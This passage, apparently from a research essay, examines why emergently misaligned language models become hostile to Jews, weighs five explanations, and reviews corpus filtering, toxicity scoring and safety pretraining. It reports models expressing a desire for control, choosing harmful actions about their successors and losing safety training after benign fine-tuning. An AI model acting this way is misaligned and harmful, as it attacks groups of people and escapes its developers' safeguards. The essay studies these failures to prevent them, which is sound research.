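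The choice of dataset also affects which kinds of misbehaviour appear. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test of eight misaligned behaviours and shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can have different profiles. However, Weckauff and colleagues cite research which found that models trained on different datasets develop similar internal representations of misalignment. Different datasets may therefore lead models to a common region of their internal representations without producing one fixed set of behaviours.

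General misalignment can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI's insecure-code model became almost fully aligned again after training on 120 examples of secure code, which counts against calling general misalignment an attractor of training. Running the same test for antisemitism would require measuring the model's hostility to Jews and to other groups before and after this retraining.

### Five accounts of the hostility to Jews

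According to the explanatory-structure account, which is the fifth premise, a misaligned model turns to antisemitism because the story of a Jewish plot can explain almost anything. The story's long history of use supports this, as does the experiment by Corso and colleagues, in which models instructed to hold conspiracy beliefs on one theme extended them to others. But training on insecure code gives a model nothing to explain, and none of the persona features identified so far concerns secret plots. AE Studio also found extreme hostility when it asked about the future of groups rather than the causes of events.

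A narrower version of the account avoids these problems. A villain persona could become more influential in a model for reasons unrelated to Jews, and the model could then use the antisemitic story whenever a user asks why something happened. If so, the gap between Jews and other groups should be widest for questions about causes, and the answers should describe plots as well as make threats.

The simplest explanation is that a model more readily produces hostile text about a group when its training data contains more of it. This would explain the switch from little-known ethnic groups to familiar targets in the audit by Dutta and colleagues.

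Frequency explains AE Studio's result less well. Each of those questions already named a group, so the relevant measure is the share of text about that group that is hostile, not the total amount of hostile text. In the forum posts that Zannettou and colleagues sampled, this share was at most one and a half times as high for Jews as for Black people, far short of a fivefold gap. The comparison is rough, because these forums are a poor substitute for a whole training corpus and AE Studio counted only the most extreme answers about Jews. If the frequency account is right, the ranking of targets should match counts of hostile text in the corpus and should change when the corpus is in another language.

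A third possibility is that a model that adopts a villain's persona picks up Nazi antisemitism with it, because the Nazis are modern culture's standard example of evil. The Nazi passage among the toxic persona's strongest examples supports this, as do the insecure-code model's dinner invitations to Hitler and Goebbels. In December 2025, Betley and a partly different team reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless personal details that match Hitler's life can lead it to take on his persona and become broadly misaligned. Models therefore seem to link Hitler's biography to his views, so training on the biography can also bring out the views.

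Unlike those personal details, which pointed to Hitler, insecure code does not point to any particular villain. Misaligned models have also named Stalin and Skynet, and the persona features found so far relate more to domination in general than to Nazism. If the account is right, hostile answers about Jews should often refer to the Nazis and threaten violence more than they allege plots. Hostility towards Roma and disabled people, whom the Nazis also murdered, should rise too, though perhaps by less, since English-language writing about the Nazis discusses them less. Subtracting the villain feature should remove most of the gap.

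The loss-of-inhibition account holds that fine-tuning merely weakens the effects of post-training, so the model goes back to predicting web text, including antisemitism. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a Qwen model: the base model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after training on insecure code. The assistant gave a very low probability to an answer expressing a wish to kill people. The base model and the insecure-code model gave it much higher probabilities, which were similar to each other.

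*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reaches a similar conclusion using GPT-4o. After training on insecure code, the model expressed religious beliefs as if it were a person and played a convincing drunk. Unmodified GPT-4o judged many of its answers more likely to be human. A researcher from the original study replied that the important comparison was with models trained on secure code, which had also become less coherent without becoming misaligned. Giordani's comparison of answer probabilities also leaves out models trained on secure code.

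Other evidence is mixed. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned. Misalignment therefore does not always require malice in the training data. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning suppressed features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity. Strengthening the assistant-identity feature in Meta's Llama cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

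But when the same team strengthened 50 random features in each of three models, misaligned answers almost never appeared, so general disruption is not enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice. If loss of inhibition explains the antisemitism, a base model asked the same questions in a suitable format should already rank groups as the misaligned model does.

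According to the reversal account, if fine-tuning turns a model against its safety training, the behaviour that developers suppressed most firmly might change most. Developers probably take particular care to train assistants not to praise Hitler or deny the Holocaust. The account would fit the contrast between AE Studio's misaligned GPT-4o and ordinary GPT, which showed no extra bias on conspiracy theories about Jews in the tests that Senkfor reported.

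Giordani also offers some support for reversal. The insecure-code examples and the classroom examples contain identical code, but they often pushed the Qwen assistant's internal numbers in unrelated or opposite directions. Part of this opposition may come from the method, because Giordani subtracted the average direction before comparing the examples. If that average covered both datasets together, subtracting it would make them look more opposed.

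The stronger evidence is against reversal. GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less training to reverse. The insecure-code model in the original experiment also kept refusing most harmful requests, whereas a full reversal should have made it comply. Neither experiment compared groups, so safety training could still affect which groups a misaligned model attacks. If it does, models without safety training should show a smaller gap between attacks on Jews and attacks on other groups.

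These accounts can combine. For example, fine-tuning could weaken the assistant persona and strengthen a villain persona, which then repeats whatever hostile text was most common in the training data. The evidence so far is strongest for a villain persona as a cause of misalignment in general. For antisemitism in particular, no experiment supports explanatory structure over the other accounts.

### An experiment to separate them

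The accounts predict different answers to two kinds of questions, one about the cause of an invented disaster and one about the future of a named group.

| Account | Who caused an invented disaster? | What should happen to a named group? | Most telling comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory structure | Jews, far more often than other groups | A smaller gap, with some talk of plots | The gap is widest for questions about causes |
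| Frequency | Groups that the corpus blames most often | Hostility matches the share of hostile text about each group | The ranking changes with the language of the corpus |
| Emblem of evil | No strong tendency to blame Jews | Threats against Jews, often with Nazi references | Hostility to Roma and disabled people also rises |
| Loss of inhibition | The same groups that the base model blames | The same ranking as in the base model | The base model shows the gap before any fine-tuning |
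| Reversal | Groups that safety training protected most | The same protected groups fare worst | The gap shrinks in models without safety training |

To test all five, researchers would need an open model with a published corpus, such as Olmo 3, whose web data Vetter and colleagues searched. They would prepare three versions: the base model, an assistant without safety training and an assistant with it. They would fine-tune separate copies of each on insecure code, bad financial advice and, as a control, secure code, and keep the originals as a baseline.

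The list of groups should include Jews, Muslims, Black people, women, Roma, disabled people and Freemasons, who are a non-ethnic target of conspiracy theories. Questions about dull afternoons or dinner guests would test whether the model brings up these groups unprompted.

Graders would record the target of each hostile answer and whether it contains a threat, an insult, a reference to the Nazis or a plot that meets the five criteria for a conspiracy theory. For answers about Jews, Halevy's list of stereotypes could guide more detailed grading, since it also covers disloyalty, the killing of Jesus, the blood libel and Holocaust denial. If misaligned models turn to antisemitism because it offers an explanation for events, claims of Jewish control should increase more than accusations of greed.

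The experiment would need many answers, because extreme ones may be rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 answers about each group to distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% by the usual statistical standards. They would also need several separately trained copies of each model. Vetter and colleagues point out that their own 240 answers per model came from eight questions and one training run, so they are not independent.

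Steering could then test causes more directly. Researchers would look for a feature that responds to stories of secret plots in general, and subtract either that feature or the villain feature from the misaligned models. Suppose the models blame Jews for invented disasters. If subtracting the plot feature stops the blame but not threats against other groups, the structure of conspiracy stories matters. If only subtracting the villain feature stops the blame, antisemitism's role as an emblem of evil is the better explanation.

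Researchers could use long conversations to test whether antisemitism is an attractor. They would start each misaligned model on subjects such as baking, tax or football, let it continue for 50 rounds, and estimate *a* and *b* for every group. In half of the conversations that reached hostility toward Jews, a user would change the subject. Antisemitism would meet the definition of an attractor if the models returned to hostility toward Jews from most subjects, but did not return in the same way to hostility toward women or Muslims.

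## Filtering and other changes to training

The sixth premise is that changing the data would weaken a misaligned model's pull towards antisemitism. Nobody has published an experiment that removes antisemitic conspiracy narratives from a corpus, trains a model on the rest and then misaligns it. Researchers have removed other material, including toxic comments, text related to biological weapons and stories about dangerous AI. Their results suggest that a filter's effect depends heavily on what it removes.

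### What a toxicity filter catches

A toxicity filter consists of a classifier and a threshold. People label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, and the classifier learns from these labels to give new texts a score, usually from 0 to 1. The score estimates how offensive readers would find a text, regardless of whether its claims are true. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and discards every text that scores higher.

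Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google and Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A calm essay claiming that certain families secretly start wars may not fit that definition. The labels used for training can also understate the toxicity of such claims. In one public dataset, 54 people gave an average toxicity score of only 0.33 to a comment that accused "zionists" of wanting a third world war.

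In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Helena Mihaljević and Elisabeth Steffen ran 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter through the service. Experts had already labelled the posts by hand. The table gives the median score for "identity attack", the service's measure of hateful comments about someone's identity.

| Type of post | Median identity-attack score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to antisemitism | 0.33 |
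| Expresses or discusses antisemitism | 0.70 |
| Explicit antisemitism | 0.83 |
| Comparisons that trivialise the Holocaust | 0.63 |
| Encoded antisemitism | 0.53 |

The last three rows are subtypes of the second. Encoded antisemitism, which includes most stories about a secret elite, scored lowest of the three. Its median severe toxicity score was 0.29. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would miss more than half of the encoded posts and about a third of the explicit ones.

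The service also gave high scores to posts that condemned antisemitism. About a quarter of the posts in the second row were critical of it, and these scored higher than the posts that endorsed it on every measure except threats. A sentence about the Holocaust's unique contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity, while a flat denial of the Holocaust scored 0.13. Most of the posts with Holocaust comparisons were also critical, so the 0.63 in the table partly reflects posts objecting to such comparisons.

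Two further tests show how much single words can affect toxicity scores. Mihaljević and Steffen took 89 explicitly antisemitic posts and replaced the words for Jews with "globalist". The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 to 49, although the accusations were the same. In the other test, they added the hashtag "#Juden" ("#Jews") to all 679 posts that expressed or discussed antisemitism, and the share scoring above 0.5 rose from 49% to 68%.

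A filter with these errors could make conspiracy stories a larger share of a model's training text about Jews. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 insults, 1,000 conspiracy stories and 1,000 rebuttals of those stories, and the filter removes 70% of the insults, 40% of the stories and 60% of the rebuttals. That leaves 300 insults, 600 stories and 400 rebuttals. Stories rise from half of the hostile text to two-thirds and now outnumber the rebuttals. These numbers are invented, but the order of the removal rates follows from the scores.

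The German posts are only a rough guide to web pages, because pages are often much longer and the added hashtag hardly changed the scores of texts above 2,000 characters. Some developers also have better classifiers. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had language models rate web text from 0 to 5 for safety and give a reason for each rating. A model that can give reasons might recognise a polite conspiracy theory, but they did not measure how well theirs did so. They also note that some modern corpora still rely on a toxicity classifier from 2019.

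### Removing a whole subject

The most successful filtering experiment targeted technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of the models they removed documents related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the corpus. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

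The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects but had much less knowledge of the dangerous material. When fine-tuned on some 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they resisted relearning it far better than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after pretraining.

Although this seems encouraging for removing antisemitism, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can build lasting safeguards against technical knowledge but not against propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse. A model can learn precise technical knowledge only from a small set of documents, but it can pick up a propensity from many kinds of text because a propensity needs no precise knowledge.

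Antisemitic conspiracy theories include specific knowledge, such as the name Rothschild and the plot of the *Protocols*. But their central claim, that Jews secretly cause misfortunes, fits into one sentence, and histories, novels and rebuttals all repeat it. A filter would have to remove these texts too to keep a model from learning the claim. Even then, a user could state it in a prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

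The closest test with emergent misalignment filtered text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that stories about treacherous machines teach a model to behave like one. They trained four models that differed in what they had read about AI:

- one on an ordinary corpus
- one on a corpus without most text about AI
- one on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% invented documents in which AIs behave badly
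- one on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% invented documents in which AIs behave well

The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in situations such as designing its own successor. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Extra documents about bad AIs raised the rate to 51%, while extra documents about good AIs lowered it to 9%. So the data changed the models' default behaviour, and adding documents about good AIs reduced bad choices more than filtering did.

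All four models still became broadly misaligned when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Misalignment rates varied, but no version of the corpus consistently led to lower rates than the others.

This is only indirect evidence about antisemitism, because the filter removed text about AI but left text about human villains. If fine-tuning strengthens a villain persona learned from fiction and war memoirs, there was little reason to expect this filter to prevent it. One printed answer fits that explanation. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model wrote that men should make most decisions in all areas of life, a view it could have learned from text unrelated to AI.

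The result is also only about whether a model becomes misaligned, but the sixth premise is about whom a misaligned model attacks. Removing conspiracy theories about Jews might reduce the share of misaligned answers that are hostile to Jews even if the overall rate of misaligned answers stayed the same. Tice and colleagues did not break down their models' answers by target.

### Whether hateful text can be useful

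Some experiments suggest that a model needs to read some hateful text to recognise it well. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on corpora without toxic text wrote less of it but were also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality also made a model worse at recognising toxic text, but more likely to produce it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added hateful text on purpose. They trained small models on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan's /pol/ board that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10%, using prompts that include hateful statements about 13 groups. Perspective API scored the replies, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

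| Attempt to reduce toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering, which here shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction linked to toxicity, made the largest difference. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little such damage, and the 4chan model was still less toxic with weak steering than the other model was with strong steering.

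Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If a model was trained on little abuse, steering it away from abuse also disturbs other concepts. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction that researchers can suppress with less harm. For steered models, the benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text, and toxicity rose again above that level.

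The finding is relevant because /pol/ contains much antisemitism, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about conspiracy theories. First, the researchers measured success with the same service that gives low scores to encoded antisemitism, so a steered model could have stopped using slurs but kept hinting at a secret elite without raising its score. Second, they attacked the models with prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers, but did not fine-tune them on insecure code or bad advice. With strong steering, the prompt attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the model without 4chan text. Fine-tuning might have brought the 4chan material back more strongly in the 4chan model than in a model trained without it.

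Another approach keeps the harmful subject but changes how the text presents it. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages so that the pages explained the harm. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons.

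To test how well the effects lasted, the researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless maths problems, which is often enough to weaken safety training. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
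| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Removing all unsafe text made the model slightly worse than not filtering at all. In Maini and colleagues' figures, the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, though they write that moral education brought the largest gain. Moral education was added last, when there was less to improve, so the table can't show which addition would help most by itself.

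A follow-up by largely the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the order of the material also matters. Models trained only on safe text at first, before the rewritten pages and refusals were introduced. With ordinary text generation, base models that started on this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and those that never trained on it were the least safe. Models that started later also trained on less of the material in total, but safety did not simply improve with the amount.

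Compliance with a harmful request is different from unprompted hostility to Jews, and none of these studies compared groups. The studies are still evidence against the simplest version of the sixth premise, that a cleaner corpus always produces a safer model. For antisemitism, the equivalent of a rewritten page would be an account of who forged the *Protocols*, what claim they contain and why it is false. A toxicity filter might well discard that account because it mentions Jews and hatred.

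### Refusing and rebutting

A model whose training data never mentions the *Protocols* can't tell a user that the text is a forgery. It might also fail to recognise the same story when a user repeats it with "globalists" in place of Jews. To answer well, it has to be trained on both the theory and the evidence against it.

ADL tested this ability in ordinary chatbots for its January 2026 ranking. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 conversations with six models between August and October 2025. Grok came last. Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and the others scored around 50 or below, according to Jewish Journal. Morgan Clark, one of the researchers, said that a bare refusal did not earn full credit, because the team wanted models to debunk false premises and direct users to reliable sources.

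The models were better at rejecting classic antisemitic claims, such as Jewish control of the media, than at countering other extremist theories. They did best on survey questions and worst when a user asked for a summary of a document. In some summaries, they argued that Jews control the financial system and gave no counterargument. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the models rejected the classic claims elsewhere. They may have treated a summary as a task that didn't call for their own judgement.

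In ADL's earlier test of open models, which rewarded refusals, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 out of 1, partly because it refused almost everything. ADL left it out of most of the results. GPT-5 scored 0.75, well below the older GPT-4o at 0.94. ADL suggests the lower score may be partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of refusing, and notes that GPT-5 addressed antisemitic tropes within its answers.

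That test also searched the answers for words such as "racist" and "discriminate" and counted them as signs of harm. A rebuttal that called a theory racist could therefore count against a model, much as Perspective API penalised posts that condemned antisemitism. ADL's staff reviewed answers by hand to reduce such errors but accept that some remained. The report's finding that none of the 17 open models tried to refuse a prompt about a global Jewish conspiracy is hard to interpret, because a model can answer such a prompt by explaining why the theory is false.

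What a model learns about antisemitism in one language may not carry over to another. In March 2026, ADL put eight questions about Iran, Israel and the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. All four rejected antisemitic premises less well in Persian, The Jerusalem Post reported. When the question used a derogatory Persian word that means "Jewlike", the models mostly treated the question as one of political science. The cause could be the Persian text in their training corpora or a shortage of Persian examples in their post-training. Either way, a filter or a set of rebuttals designed for English could leave much of the problem in place.

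### Repairs after pretraining

Developers can also try to repair a model without changing its corpus, which takes far less training. The simplest method is corrective fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned its insecure-code model on 120 secure-code examples, and the model's measured misalignment fell to 0% after 30 training steps. OpenAI also reports that corrective examples can work when they are unrelated to the original bad data.

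The speed of this repair is a reason for caution, because a model that 120 examples can realign has probably kept most of what it learned in pretraining, and another small dataset might misalign it again. The test questions were also general, so the result doesn't show whether the model was still more hostile to Jews than to other groups.

Steering a model away from the toxic persona changes its internal activity directly and needs no new training examples. How well this works depends on how the model became misaligned. OpenAI used steering to suppress misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code, but it was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice.

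Fixes made late in training also tend to be fragile. Maini and colleagues taught one model to associate a warning tag with unsafe text during pretraining, and another only during fine-tuning. When generating text, both models avoided continuations that the tag was likely to follow. After further training on maths problems, the model that learned the tag in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, and the other with about 30%. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar difference with biological knowledge. A method that disrupts how a finished model processes the subject soon failed when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, while models pretrained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge.

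Training on reasons for good conduct falls between changing the corpus and repairing the finished model. *Alignment Pretraining* used invented documents about well-behaved AIs that explained why the AI rejected the bad option. Developers can add such documents late in training. When Tice and colleagues confined them to the last 1% of base-model training, the models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

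Those reasons still did not stop emergent misalignment. The moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining* lasted better, but they were tested only against further training on maths problems, which contain no bad conduct to imitate. Nobody has tested whether training a model on explanations of why conspiracy theories about Jews are false, and what they have led to, would make it less likely to repeat them after later training on insecure code.

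### The matched-removal experiment

A direct test of the sixth premise would compare models whose corpora differ only in the kind of hateful text they lack. If researchers removed conspiracy-shaped antisemitism and hostility to Jews fell, this could simply be because the model had read less hatred of Jews, or less hatred in general. They would therefore need at least four corpora:

1. the full corpus
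2. the corpus without conspiracy-shaped antisemitism
3. the corpus without an equal amount of other antisemitism, such as insults and expressions of disgust
4. the corpus without an equal amount of hate against other groups

To choose which texts to remove, coders would label a sample using the five criteria for a conspiracy theory, and a language model would apply the same criteria to the rest. A toxicity score would be a poor tool for this. The researchers would replace each removed text with a harmless one matched for length, date, language and type of website, so that all four corpora stayed the same size. Histories and rebuttals would remain in all four. A further pair of models could show the effect of removing those too.

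All the models would then get the same post-training and the same fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. The researchers would ask them who caused fictional disasters and what should happen to various groups. For each model, they would calculate the gap between the rate of hostile answers about Jews and the average rate for other groups, by subtracting the second from the first. The table gives invented numbers, in percentage points, to illustrate the gaps that three of the competing accounts might predict.

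| Text removed | Explanatory structure | Frequency | Emblem of evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-shaped antisemitism | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Other antisemitism | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Hate against other groups | 10 | 11 | 10 |

If the structure of the conspiracy story matters, removing conspiracy theories should narrow the gap much more than removing the same amount of insults. If only the quantity of hostile text matters, both removals should have similar effects, and removing hate against other groups should widen the gap slightly. If models attack Jews because they imitate Nazis, none of the removals should make much difference, since histories and novels about the Nazis would remain.

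If the filter missed much of the text it targeted, finding no difference would be hard to interpret. Before misaligning the models, the researchers should check that the filter worked. For example, they could measure the probability each base model assigns to Jews being named as the culprits in a passage about an invented plot. If that probability is still as high in the filtered model as in the others, the experiment has not yet tested the premise.

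The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, so three training runs on each of four corpora would take about 240,000 hours. Li and colleagues' small models needed fewer than 200 hours each, but models of that size may answer open-ended questions too incoherently to be useful.

A version that needs less compute would add text instead of removing it. Researchers could start with a base model trained on a carefully filtered corpus, then continue pretraining one copy on antisemitic conspiracy narratives and another on an equal amount of other hateful text. This would show whether the narratives can create the gap, though not whether they cause it in models trained on ordinary web text.

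In either version, the researchers should also ask every model, before and after it is misaligned, to summarize a document that blames Jews for a bank failure. A model trained on a corpus without conspiracy theories might rarely invent such accusations but repeat them without objection when a user supplies them.
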